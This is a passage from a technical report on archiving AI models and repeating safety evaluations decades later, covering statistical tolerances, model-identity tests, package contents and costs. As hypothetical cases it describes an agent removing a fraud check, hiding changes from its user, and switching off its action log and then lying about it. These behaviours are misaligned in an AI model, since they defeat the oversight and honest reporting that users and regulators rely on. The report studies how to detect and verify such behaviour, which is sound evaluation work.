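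Batzner and colleagues used saved answers to find faults that total scores would have hidden. They repeated 14 older tests on three models and compared the results question by question. In one test, a change in the data software had reordered the rows, so the same instructions selected different examples. In another, the original answers from a model called Pythia were empty and had all scored zero, while the new run produced text.

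### Scoring old answers again

A tester with a saved transcript can repeat the scoring without running the original model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* explains how to apply several graders to one log and keep their scores alongside the old ones. If lawyers in 2056 claimed that the grader had been too lenient, an expert could check the claim from the transcripts alone, and would need only an ordinary computer if people did the grading.

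Automatic re-scoring still depends on other software. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect score*, Inspect's re-scoring command runs the code named in the log and uses the model address recorded there. If the grader is no longer available, the tester has to choose another.

For an agent, the transcript may also not be enough. In the shop example, the scoring script has to run the payment program to test whether the fraud check works. So the archive must keep the files the agent left in the sandbox as well as its messages.

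### Recorded websites and simulated users

Generating a new transcript is harder, because something has to respond to the agent. An archive could record everything the websites sent during the original test and play it back. This works in an exact re-run, since the agent requests the same pages in the same order. In an equivalent re-run, the agent may request a page that isn't in the recording. If the recording has a 95 percent chance of containing each of 50 requested pages, it will contain all of them in only about 8 percent of runs. Recording many runs of the original test would make missing pages less likely.

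Recordings are least useful for new tests. Xue and colleagues point out that an agent working with saved pages can only follow the path that the original annotator took. If an investigator in 2040 wanted to test whether the shop agent would look up ways to hide a change from its user, the recording would need pages that no earlier agent had visited.

A replica of a website is more flexible. WebArena, a benchmark described in *WebForge* (2026), has 812 tasks on four complete web applications that run without the internet. An agent can go anywhere in them, and an archive can save them like other software. However, they cover only a small part of the web. *WebForge* says that no earlier benchmark was realistic, reproducible and large at the same time, and presents a new one meant to be all three. For many safety tests, a few invented sites may be realistic enough.

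Simulated users have a similar problem. In tau-bench, for example, a second model plays the user, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of this model can substantially affect the score. Replaying the user's saved messages works only while the agent says the same things as in the original run. Suppose the shop agent originally asked whether it could remove the fraud check, and the user replied "No". If the agent in a re-run instead asks whether the shop has made a backup, it would wrongly take the saved "No" to mean that there is no backup.

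Testers can answer the new question if the archive keeps the user model and its instructions. A new test would still need new instructions, because the old ones describe only the original situation. The archive would also have to preserve a third model, with its own template, settings and arithmetic, unless the tester had used one openly available model as both the user and the grader.

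## How close must a re-run come to the original?

How close a re-run must come to the original depends on its aim. An exact re-run requires a way to find the first difference from the original, an equivalent re-run requires a tolerance set beforehand, and a new test requires evidence that the revived model is the one the public used.

### Finding where an exact re-run goes wrong

A checksum is the simplest test of an exact re-run. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper on repeatable inference, describes 10,000 runs on two H100 machines. Each run had a checksum of the request, the token scores and the chosen tokens, and all the checksums matched. Between an A100 and an H100, the scores differed by about 0.0000001, which is enough to change a checksum completely.

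A checksum shows whether two outputs are identical but not why they differ. Counting matching tokens is not much better, because if an answer diverges at token 103, most of the later tokens may differ too. The tester can avoid this by feeding the saved answer into the revived model and comparing its scores with the original's at every position. A different choice at token 103 then doesn't affect the comparison at token 104. This is also quicker, because a model can process many tokens at once but has to generate them one at a time.

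Saved intermediate numbers also show which step of the calculation went wrong, but a full set takes megabytes per token. *DiFR* describes a much smaller fingerprint. The software combines the thousands of numbers that represent a token inside the model into perhaps eight, using fixed random weights. This step almost always keeps lists that were far apart from ending up close together. Two tokens were enough to distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the 16-bit original. Detecting a subtler change took between 0.4 and 30 bytes per token, depending on the model and the chips. At 30 bytes, fingerprints for a test's 300,000 output tokens would fit in nine megabytes.

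The fingerprint shows that this model produces these numbers when given this text, but not that the model wrote the text. This weakness would matter in court, because a dishonest developer could write harmless answers by hand, feed them to the model and save valid fingerprints.

### How far apart two honest runs can be

Take a test in which a model gave harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 requests, or 2 percent. The standard error, the usual measure of how much such a rate varies by chance, is

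√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.0044

or 0.44 percentage points. For the difference between two independent runs it is √2 times as large, or 0.63 points. About 95 percent of differences fall within 1.96 standard errors, which is 1.2 points. A second run of the unchanged model could easily produce 10 harmful answers, or 30. If the rule were simply that the two results must lie within one point of each other, an unchanged model would fail about 11 percent of the time.

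This calculation assumes that every request is equally likely to produce a harmful answer, which is the worst case for a re-run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes variation in a model's answers to the same question from variation due to the choice of questions. A re-run uses the same questions, so only the first kind matters. Suppose 15 of the requests always produce a harmful answer, 10 do so half the time and the other 975 never do. The average is still 20 harmful answers, but the counts from two runs would differ by four or fewer about 95 percent of the time.

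A single run can't show which of these cases applies, so the developer should run the original test at least twice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this with 40 versions of two small models. On 180 questions about whether a model would seek more power or resources than its task needed, two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 points. Results for one unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so a re-run of the original model would often have fallen outside a narrower tolerance.

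A perfect score is uncertain too. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 requests, its true rate could still be about 0.3 percent, because a model with that rate would get a perfect score about 5 percent of the time. At a million similar requests a day, that rate would produce about 3,000 harmful answers daily.

### Testing for equivalence

A small test finds no significant difference between almost any two models, so finding none between a re-run and the original doesn't show that the re-run succeeded. Kaplan used 35 harmful requests, and one model's refusal rate fell from 87 to 79 percent after extra training on correct medical advice. That drop could have been due to chance, because with so few requests the test could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points.

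An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance. The re-run passes only if the data rule this out. The tester calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies within the tolerance. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one for an increase and one for a decrease.

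Suppose the re-run gives 24 harmful answers instead of 20, and the tolerance is one percentage point. If the tester treats the runs as independent, the difference is 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.66. The interval runs from −0.7 to 1.5 points. Its upper end exceeds the tolerance, so the re-run fails, even though chance alone could easily produce a difference of four answers.

The tester can get a narrower interval by comparing the runs request by request. Suppose eight answers changed from harmless to harmful and four changed the other way. The other 988 requests, which had the same result both times, add no noise to the difference. The standard error is now about √12 / 1,000, or 0.35 points, and the interval runs from −0.2 to just under 1.0. The same 24 answers now narrowly pass.

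The number of requests needed for an 80 percent chance of passing, if the model really is unchanged, is about

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *c* / *m*²

where *m* is the tolerance and *c* is the share of requests whose result changes. For independent runs, 2*p*(1 − *p*) takes the place of *c*. With a harmful rate of 2 percent and 1.2 percent of results changing, this gives:

| Tolerance | Independent runs | Paired by request |
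|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,360 requests | 1,030 requests |
| 0.5 points | 13,400 | 4,100 |
| 0.25 points | 53,700 | 16,400 |

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses this method to check whether compressed models match their originals. Its formula uses 0.842 where it should use 1.282, so an unchanged model has only a 60 percent chance of passing, and the published tables understate the number of questions needed by more than a quarter. Across 1,707 comparisons, paired tests typically needed about a quarter as many questions as independent ones, and this advantage is the same with either figure.

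The assumed 1.2 percent is plausible for a re-run on different equipment. In Kadadekar's experiments, varying the batch size changed between 0 and 2.39 percent of safety labels. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama model with eight billion weights on about 25,000 exam questions. They then repeated the test with the same setup, with another server program, with one chip instead of eight, and with an older type of chip. Between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but overall accuracy changed by at most 0.14 percentage points.

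The right tolerance depends on what people want to know. If they disagree about whether the true rate was 3 or 20 percent, a tolerance of five points is ample. But for a model with a 2 percent rate, even a one-point tolerance allows a true rate anywhere from 1 to 3 percent, which may be too loose for comparing two generations of models.

Whoever sets the tolerance must do so before seeing the new result, because otherwise they could choose one that gives the answer they want. This is rarely done even today. Singh examined 16 public claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None had stated a numerical tolerance in advance or included the individual answers for the tests it relied on.

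### Repeating the original test

Running each request several times and averaging the results reduces the noise further. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. If two typical models take it once each and the analysis ignores pairing, their scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

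In the example with 20 harmful answers, running all 1,000 requests ten times in both 2026 and 2056 would reduce the likely chance difference from 1.2 points to 0.4. If the developer ran the test only once in 2026, ten runs in 2056 would reduce it only to 0.9, and a million runs wouldn't get it below about 0.87. Later runs can't reduce the noise in the original result, so the developer has to repeat the test before retiring the model.

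Answers to the same request tend to be alike, so ten answers to each of 1,000 requests provide less information than 10,000 independent results. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating error bars, cites Miller's finding that error bars that account for this similarity can be more than three times as wide as the ones testers usually report.

A later tester with little computing power may want to re-run only part of a test. Kübler and colleagues gave a model an exam of 12,032 questions ten times with some randomness and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Dropping these nearly halved the test, but the remaining questions still included 2,116 of the 2,472 whose answers changed when they compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. An archive could mark the borderline requests in a safety test the same way. It should still keep the rest, because an error such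 as a wrong prompt template could cause failures on requests that the original model always refused.

### Matching totals can hide changes

Two runs can have the same total even though many individual answers differ. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. A safety test could show a 2 percent failure rate both times while failures on weapons requests doubled and failures on copyright requests disappeared. Evaluators should therefore report how many answers changed in each direction and apply the tolerance to each serious category as well as to the total.

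The same fault can also affect some kinds of task much more than others. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) had an AI model grade answers on a seven-point scale, with a tolerance of 0.3 points fixed in advance. Storing a model's weights in 3 bits lowered scores by 0.1 points on simple arithmetic problems but by 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. An archive that tested a revived model with this fault only on the simple problems would have passed it.

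That study also included models with known damage, to check that the test could detect it. A later tester could do the same by damaging a copy of the revived model, for example by rounding its weights to 3 bits. If the damaged copy also passes, the test is too weak to provide much evidence about the undamaged one.

A match also applies only to the settings used. In the drift study, Kaplan trained one version of a small reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and another on correct advice. When the models could reason before answering, the first behaved well on the questions about power and resources only 1.2 points less often than the second, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. A re-run with reasoning on could therefore pass even if it used the wrong model.

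A single tolerance may not suit every stage of an agent's task. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes a separate measure and limit for each stage of a workflow. A stage with a fixed random seed might have a narrow numerical limit, while a stage that writes free text might have a limit on how much the meaning can change. The checker repeats each stage several times from its saved input and accepts the stage if the median difference is within the limit. Because each stage starts from saved input, an early difference doesn't carry into later comparisons.

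### Is it the same model?

Matching a few scores is weak evidence that a revived model is the right one, since two different models can both refuse 98 percent of harmful requests. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a stronger method that compares the text of the models' answers. It requires several randomly sampled answers to each prompt from both systems, but no access to their weights or probabilities.

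The method counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose the original model's answers agree with each other at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do the revived model's, but an original and a revived answer agree at only 17. The distance between the systems is then

20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6

If the models were identical, the distance would be close to zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could arise by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time.

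With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77 percent of the time, with a 5 percent rate of false alarms. It nearly always detected a different model, except for some pairs within the Llama family, which it told apart about three-quarters of the time. It was much weaker at telling a model in a 16-bit format from the same model in FP32, but this matters little for an archive. The archive needs to keep only a few hundred short answers to use the test.

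Methods that use the model's probabilities are more sensitive. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple measure that adds up the smaller of the two probabilities for every token, Σ min(*p*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ), so identical models score 100 percent. In Yuan and colleagues' example, where "know" and "have" swapped places, the re-run failed when judged by the chosen word, but its probabilities still overlapped with the original's by up to 96.9 percent. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, could detect one step of extra training by averaging the probabilities of a single output token over repeated requests.

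*DiFR* also uses the random seed. In one common way of drawing a token, the program gives each token *i* a random number *g*ᵢ and picks the token with the largest *z*ᵢ + *Tg*ᵢ, where *z*ᵢ is the token's score and *T* is the temperature. With the same seed, only differences in the scores can change the choice. More than 98 percent of tokens matched between honest systems. When a token doesn't match, the tester calculates how far the recorded token's total was below the largest total. A gap of 0.05 could easily come from rounding, while frequent gaps of 2 or more suggest a different model or seed.

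The table shows roughly how many tokens this method needed to recognise three kinds of change almost perfectly for a model with 30 billion weights, with false alarms limited to 1 percent.

| Change | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 300 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 1,000 |
| Saved results from earlier tokens compressed to 8 bits | 10,000 |

The standard scoring did not detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. A variant that focuses on rare large shortfalls was better at detecting small changes.

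Someone still has to decide which differences are acceptable. Running the same model's weights in another well-known program caused differences about as large as the 8-bit compression did. The researchers left that program out of their main set of honest systems, but they acknowledge that this choice is up to the user. An archive could make the choice easier by recording how much scores vary across several kinds of chip and program while they all still work.

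### What audits of hosts have found

Companies that host open models provide a natural experiment, because they all claim to run the same weights for a given model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some were further from the original than a different model would have been.

A re-run can differ from the original even when the weights are correct. *DiFR* reports a check of five hosts of a small Llama model in November 2025. Two were about as close to the reference as their advertised number formats would suggest, and three were further away. Two of those three used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap.

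Unofficial resellers look worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three of them, using ordinary exam questions and two sets of harmful requests. The service sold as DeepSeek-Chat failed in nearly every comparison. *KBF* (2026) examined 42 services on 11 such platforms and flagged 12 as inconsistent with the advertised model. Ten of the 12 were sold as one of two expensive Claude models.

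Even a host that is usually accurate can cause problems in long tasks. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured the average and most extreme deviations of seven hosted DeepSeek services. Neither measure was closely related to scores on a science exam. But services with large extreme deviations tended to do worse on Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, as the tasks gave them more chances to go wrong. Seven services are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that a revived model should pass a test on long tasks before anyone uses it for agent evaluations.

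If a tester runs the original evaluation through a hosting service, the published score may come from a different model than the one reported. The tester can guard against this by running an identity test on the service the same day and saving the answers.

### A failure that happened once

Sometimes a dispute is about a single transcript. Suppose that in one of 1,000 runs in 2026, an agent switched off the log that recorded its actions and then lied about it. Thirty years later, people want to know whether this happened. If the true rate is one in 1,000, another 1,000 runs have a 37 percent chance of not showing it. An equivalence test that compares aggregate results with a tolerance of one percentage point would pass a revived model that never does it. Reproducing the transcript itself would require an exact re-run, for example one that imitates the original chip's arithmetic.

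A regulator should not judge a model by a single transcript. If a different batch size would have made the agent behave well, the transcript is one draw from many possible ones, and the regulator should care about how likely the behavior is. A developer could equally point to one lucky run in which nothing went wrong. But knowing how likely the behavior is doesn't tell a court whether someone invented the transcript. A rare failure can also still matter. At a billion requests a day, a failure with a probability of one in a million per request happens about 1,000 times daily.

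Researchers have found ways to estimate the probability of rare behaviors. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each request in a set was to produce a particular bad behavior. The highest probability rose predictably with the number of requests, so they could forecast the risk for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

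*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a single request. If that probability is one in 10,000, a set of 500 ordinary samples has a 95 percent chance of containing no harmful answers. The researchers changed the model's internal numbers to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. They could then estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an archive with the weights could offer and a hosted service normally doesn't.

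To check the disputed transcript, a tester can restore the saved environment to the moment just before the agent switched off the log, and run the restored model from there 1,000 times. If it switches off the log in 40 runs, the behavior was not a fluke caused by rounding, and the transcript is believable. If it never does, the probability at that step is probably below 0.3 percent. The tester can then feed the original transcript into the model and check the probability it assigns to each recorded token. A command with a probability of one in 500 is unusual but possible, while a probability of one in a trillion means that either the restored system is wrong or somebody has altered the transcript.

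## What would a complete package contain, and what would it cost?

An archivist could use existing practices to assemble a complete package for repeating an AI evaluation, although no published standard describes one. For a hypothetical open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with a trillion parameters in BF16, the package would take up about 2.3 TB. Keeping it for 30 years and regularly checking that it works might cost about $500,000, roughly nine-tenths of it for engineers' time.

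### Folder by folder

The package might look like this:

```
model-2026/
  bagit.txt                  declares the package format
  manifest-sha512.txt        checksums of everything in data/
  data/
    0-description/           less than 1 GB
    1-weights/               2,000 GB
    2-code/                     40 GB
    3-arithmetic/                5 GB
    4-evaluation/              250 GB
    5-transcripts/               1 GB
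    6-reference-outputs/         8 GB
```

Apart from the weights, the sizes are rough guesses for a test with both single questions and agent tasks.

A later user would start with the description folder, which is all plain text. It states the aim (for example, an equivalent re-run within one percentage point), gives the licence and lists the other folders. It also describes the architecture, in lines such as these:

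```
layers                   60
numbers per token        7168
versions of G, U and D   384 per layer, 8 used per token
number format            BF16, defined in formats.txt
rotary base              500000
rotary pairs             first half of list with second half
normalisation epsilon    0.000001
start marker             added once, by the prompt template
```

The last four lines are settings that a programmer could easily guess wrongly.

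The weights folder holds the safetensors files, the specification of that format, the tokenizer, and the first few values of each array in decimal. The code folder has the short C program that runs the model. It also has two containers, one with a compiled copy of that program and one with the developer's original serving software.

Only an exact re-run requires the arithmetic folder. It holds a simulator of the original chip, a real chip's outputs for many test inputs, the order in which each kernel adds numbers, and the batch size at every step.

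The evaluation folder contains the exact tokens of the single questions, the harness, the sandbox images and the grading instructions. The grader, an open model with 100 billion weights, takes up most of the folder's 250 GB. The transcripts folder has every answer and label from several runs of the original test, plus the files that agents left in their sandboxes. The last folder has the reference outputs, except a few that the archive withholds to test new programs.

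Developers of open models already publish some of this. A typical release includes weights, a tokenizer, settings, a licence and a README, according to slides from ModelPack, a packaging project. These files would fill most of the weights folder and part of the description. The developer would have to produce most of the rest.

The nearest existing proposal is the "Algorithm Preservation Package" in *Algorithms, Archives, and the Layers We Usually Forget*, by metaarchivist, an archivist who writes a newsletter. It has five parts: the code and its containers, records of design decisions, logs of what the algorithm did, the data it depends on, and policy documents. For machine learning, it would include the training code and the training data or a description of it, because a file of weights "cannot explain how or why a decision was made". An investigator might need these to learn why a model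 treats some people unfairly, but running the model again doesn't require them, so this report's package, described above, leaves them out. The metaarchivist proposal includes validation samples but no step for running the preserved algorithm on them.

### Side by side with SIARD

| SIARD archive | Model package | How well they correspond |
|---|---|---|
| Table data | Weights | Both are complete, but only the table data has meaning on its own |
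| Schema (tables, columns and keys) | Architecture description (arrays, shapes and constants) | Closely |
| Vendor's original data type | Original number format and quantisation rule | Closely, but optional in SIARD and essential for a model |
| Stored procedures, as text | Inference code | Poorly, because the inference code has to run |
| Number of rows in each table | Reference outputs | Partly, because both are checks |
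| Saved queries | Requests, harness and grader | Partly |
| None | Arithmetic specification | No counterpart |
| None | Original transcripts | No counterpart |
| None | Stated tolerance | No counterpart |

Row counts and reference outputs both let a later user check the archive against a record of the original, but reference outputs take much more work to check. A SIARD file gives the number of rows in each table, and a short program can count them in seconds. An archivist can count a model's weights just as easily, but the count would be right even if the model's description had the wrong rotary base. To check the reference outputs, someone has to rebuild the model.

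The empty cells in the SIARD column are all empty because a query on an archived table has one right answer. SIARD therefore doesn't need to record how a particular computer calculated that answer or how far a later answer may differ.

### What existing standards cover

An archive could build most of this package from existing standards, but none of those described here requires testing that the model still runs.

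BagIt, a simple format that many libraries use, could provide the outer layer. *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)* (Kunze, Littman and colleagues, 2018) defines a bag as a folder containing a short declaration, a subfolder called data and at least one manifest, which lists every file in data with its checksum. A bag has no size limit, and an archive can later add a manifest with a stronger type of checksum. A bag is "complete" if every required and listed file is present, and "valid" if all the checksums match as well. The checking software treats the files as plain bytes, so a bag with the wrong tokenizer can still be valid. BagIt also allows a sender to replace a file with a web address, which would be a bad idea in a package meant to last 30 years.

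BagIt's checksums detect accidental damage, but somebody who alters a file can alter its checksum too. A digital signature would reveal the change. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which a developer signs a single list of checksums for the weights, settings, tokenizer and other files. Anyone with the public key can then confirm who signed the files and that they haven't changed. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the company's Granite models this way. A signature could be valuable evidence in court, but it doesn't show that the package can still be run.

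METS and PREMIS are standards that archives use to describe what a package contains and what has happened to it. METS serves mainly as an inventory of files and folders, for example in the packages of meemoo, a Flemish archive organisation. PREMIS's *Hierarchical Listing of Semantic Units* requires an identifier and a format for every file, but checksums and essential attributes are optional. Version 3.0 of PREMIS lets archives describe hardware and software as separate objects, so one description of an A100 could serve every model that ran on it.

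PREMIS can also record that someone has run the model, since the Library of Congress's *Event Type* lists "execution" as an event. Each event must have a date, but the outcome is optional. An archive could therefore record that a team ran the model in 2036 but not whether the run succeeded.

The European E-ARK specifications combine these standards by defining a folder structure and the use of METS and PREMIS within it, according to DLM Forum's *Common specification for Information Packages (CSIP)*. The DILCIS Board's rules for databases allow one package to hold several versions of the same content, such as an old SIARD file and a new one. A model package could hold 16-bit and 4-bit weights in the same way. The rules recommend but do not require that the SIARD file be valid and that the package include a validation report. The document's section on requirements for packages in long-term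 storage contains only the words "None yet".

The software industry's standards describe AI models in more detail, mainly so that companies can track what they use. SPDX, a format for listing software components, has a section for AI. SPDX's *AI* sets only two conditions specific to AI, both about licences. The download location will probably be the least useful field by 2056, but nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists it as compulsory and the fields for a model's limitations and test results as optional.

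CycloneDX is a similar format, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made version 1.7 an official standard. The sample entry in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes a text-to-speech model with a word error rate of 3.2 percent and a confidence interval from 3.0 to 3.5 percent. The interval is helpful, but the entry has neither the test sentences nor the scoring code, so nobody could repeat the measurement from it. It gives the architecture as "transformer" and "audio-instruct-encoder", far too little to write a program from. The standard's wording, as reproduced by the software library SBoM, only recommends including such details.

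Unlike these inventories, ModelPack packages the model itself. CNCF's *Advancing AI Model Interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026) describes it as an open standard for distributing models through the servers that companies already use for containers. The fields in Docker's *modelpack* (2026) include the number format, the quantisation method and a checksum for each part, but the architecture can again be a single word such as "transformer". CNCF (2025) acknowledged that the format includes only part of a model's metadata and treats the model's files as "opaque binaries". Docker also has its own format, and its software drops some metadata when converting from ModelPack.

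These gaps cause little trouble for a company that runs its models every day, because its engineers notice at once when a model stops working, but an archive might not open a package for ten years. The archive could use BagIt for the checksums, METS and PREMIS for the records, and a signature for proof of origin, but it would need its own rule requiring every package to include reference outputs and the result of a successful run.

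### What 30 years would cost

Storage is cheap. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Glacier Deep Archive for data that customers read less than once a year. In September 2026 it cost $0.99 per terabyte per month, so storing a 2.3 TB package would cost about $27 a year, or $820 over 30 years. Retrieving the whole package would cost another $6 if a two-day wait were acceptable, plus any charges for moving the data out of Amazon's cloud. The price may not fall, since StorageNewsletter (2019) reported that it was already a dollar in April 2019. If it doubled, 30 years of storage would still cost less than $1,700.

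Tape is even cheaper per terabyte, but the archive has to buy the equipment. BackupWorks' *Tape Media* lists a 30 TB cartridge of the newest type, LTO-10, for $265, and one cartridge could hold 13 of these packages. BackupWorks sells the 40 TB version for $499, which is more per terabyte. The archive can't expect a new drive to read 30-year-old cartridges. MagStor's *LTO-10 has been shipping since January* (2026) reports that LTO-10 drives can't read tapes from older generations. An archive should therefore copy everything to new tapes about every ten years, while a working drive for the old ones still exists.

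Running the model requires more hardware than storing it. Two servers, each with eight large AI chips, have enough memory for 2 TB of weights. Buying them could cost more than everything else combined, but renting them would cost $64 an hour, assuming $4 per chip per hour. At 1,000 tokens per second, an agent test of 1,000 tasks with 100,000 tokens each would take about 28 hours and cost about $1,800.

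An ordinary workstation with a large disk and no AI chips would be enough to compare a new program with the reference outputs. The program can load one layer's weights, about 34 GB, process 1,000 saved tokens, and then load the next layer. This model uses about 30 billion of its weights for each token, so one processor core doing a billion multiply-and-add steps per second would need a little over eight hours for the 1,000 tokens.

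The table combines these costs at today's prices. It assumes that an engineer costs $25,000 a month and that the archive tests the package every five years by having a team rebuild the model from it. The price of tape drives and the labor time are guesses too.

| Item | Basis | Cost over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud copy | $0.99 per terabyte per month | $820 |
| Three tape copies | Three $265 cartridges, replaced twice | $2,400 |
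| Tape drives | One $10,000 drive for each set of tapes | $30,000 |
| Rented AI chips | 40 hours for the original recordings and for each of six tests | $18,000 |
| Preparing the package | Six months of an engineer's time | $150,000 |
| Six tests of the package | Two months of an engineer's time for each | $300,000 |

The total is about $501,000, of which $450,000 is for engineers. Cloud storage and tape cartridges together make up less than 1 percent of that. Even if the engineers took half as long, their time would still account for more than 80 percent of the total.

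Storage accounts for a larger share of the cost when a lab keeps many versions of one model. Suppose it saves 500 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different stages of training. At 2 TB each, they take up 1,000 TB. One cloud copy would cost about $356,000 over 30 years, and the cartridges for three tape copies would add $81,000. The cost of engineers might hardly change, because all the checkpoints use the same code and a test could cover just a few of them. Recording reference outputs might take an hour per checkpoint on the rented chips, which would cost $32,000 for all 500. The whole collection would cost about $970,000, and each additional checkpoint would add less than $1,000, compared with $501,000 for the first model.

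The lab could save most of the cloud cost by using tape. It could also leave out the optimizer state, the numbers needed to resume training but not to run the model, which often take up several times as much space as the weights.

### Rebuilding the model as a drill

The tests in the budget are restoration drills. Every five years, the archive gives a copy of the package to a team that has never had access to the developer's software. The team works on clean machines without an internet connection and can't ask the developer for help. It then does the following:

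1. It reads the package from tape and verifies the checksums.
2. It writes a new inference program from the description, using the C program only if it gets stuck.
3. It gives the new program the recorded inputs and compares the intermediate numbers layer by layer, then the token scores.
4. It repeats the comparison with the inputs that the archive had withheld.
5. It re-runs part of the evaluation, including the grader and some agent tasks, and applies the stated tolerance.
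6. It lists everything it had to guess or already knew, and the archive adds this information to the package.

A drill can find omissions that a check of the existing files would miss. Suppose the description leaves out the rotary base. No file is missing, every checksum matches and the signature is valid, but the new program's numbers stop matching the saved ones at the first rotation. The team therefore finds the gap and can try common values for the base until the numbers agree. Tonkin and Tourte list a failure to describe preprocessing steps among the reasons other researchers can't reproduce machine-learning results, and a checksum wouldn't reveal that kind of omission either.

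The first drill should take place within a year of packing, before the developer retires the original system. If the team finds in 2027 that a setting is missing, someone at the company can look it up, but by 2047 the company may not exist. If the team succeeds, the archive should also keep the team's new program so that the next team can compare two independently written versions.

A drill in 2031 is easier than a real re-run in 2056 because the team will still know what BF16 is and how most language models work. They may fill a gap in the package from memory without noticing it. Using an AI agent could greatly reduce the largest cost in the table, but it would create the same problem. The agent may have learned the original software's code in training, so it could write a correct program from an incomplete package. One remedy is to require a comment beside every constant in the new program,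 giving the file and line in the package where it came from. A constant without a source would then count as a gap even if the program worked.

No archive appears to have carried out such a drill with a large language model. The closest examples, such as the two rebuilds of one-page virtual machines, are much smaller. Those rebuilds exposed gaps that no checksum could have revealed.

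## Who would keep the package, and under what rules?

Only the developer of a closed model has its weights, so nobody else can archive the model without the developer's help. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights for as long as the company exists. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor New York's new AI law requires a developer to keep a withdrawn model in working order. An archive that received the weights would have to protect them from theft for decades.

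### What developers have promised

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of any later model it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason is that researchers still have a lot to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with current ones. When Anthropic retires a model, it also writes a report that includes an interview with the model about its development and use.

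Anthropic's promise to keep the weights doesn't mention inference code, prompt templates or evaluations, and it gives outsiders no right of access. Anthropic says keeping the weights lets it make old models available again, but that is true only if its engineers can still run them.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use it, and developers can request access through the API, the interface that other companies' programs use. Anthropic did not commit to keeping every model available. By the end of November it had retired seven more, and its *Model deprecations* page says that requests to retired models fail. Anthropic withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its name. It gives at least 60 days' notice before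 retiring a model, so outside testers have at least that long to record a last set of answers.

Outside testers can lose access to settings that a test needs even while the model is still in service. In the API version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting and two related ones. Older versions of the API still accept them, but not for Claude 4.7 and later models, so outside testers can no longer use greedy decoding with those models. Anthropic's own engineers presumably still can, which is another reason for the developer to record the reference outputs.

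OpenAI has said much less. When it withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would keep the weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians, as LatestLY reported. He didn't say who would get access or when. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* covers GPT-4o, which left ChatGPT in February 2026. It explains what happens to users' conversations and gives business customers until April to stop using the model in their custom versions of ChatGPT.

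Users of GPT-4o have campaigned to save it, and their demands have shrunk. At first they wanted the model back in ChatGPT. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights, or at least promise not to delete them. The coalition argued that OpenAI's own safety report had rated the model a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action. OpenAI had not responded by October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 量子位.

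Google appears to have made no public promise about weights either. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes retired models as "permanently deactivated", which means customers can't use them but leaves open whether Google keeps a copy. xAI has gone further than any of these companies by releasing the weights of some of its models, which anyone with enough disk space can archive. *Open Source GPT-4o*, one of the campaign's petitions, points out that xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and of Grok-2.5 in August 2025.

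### Is it a good idea to promise?

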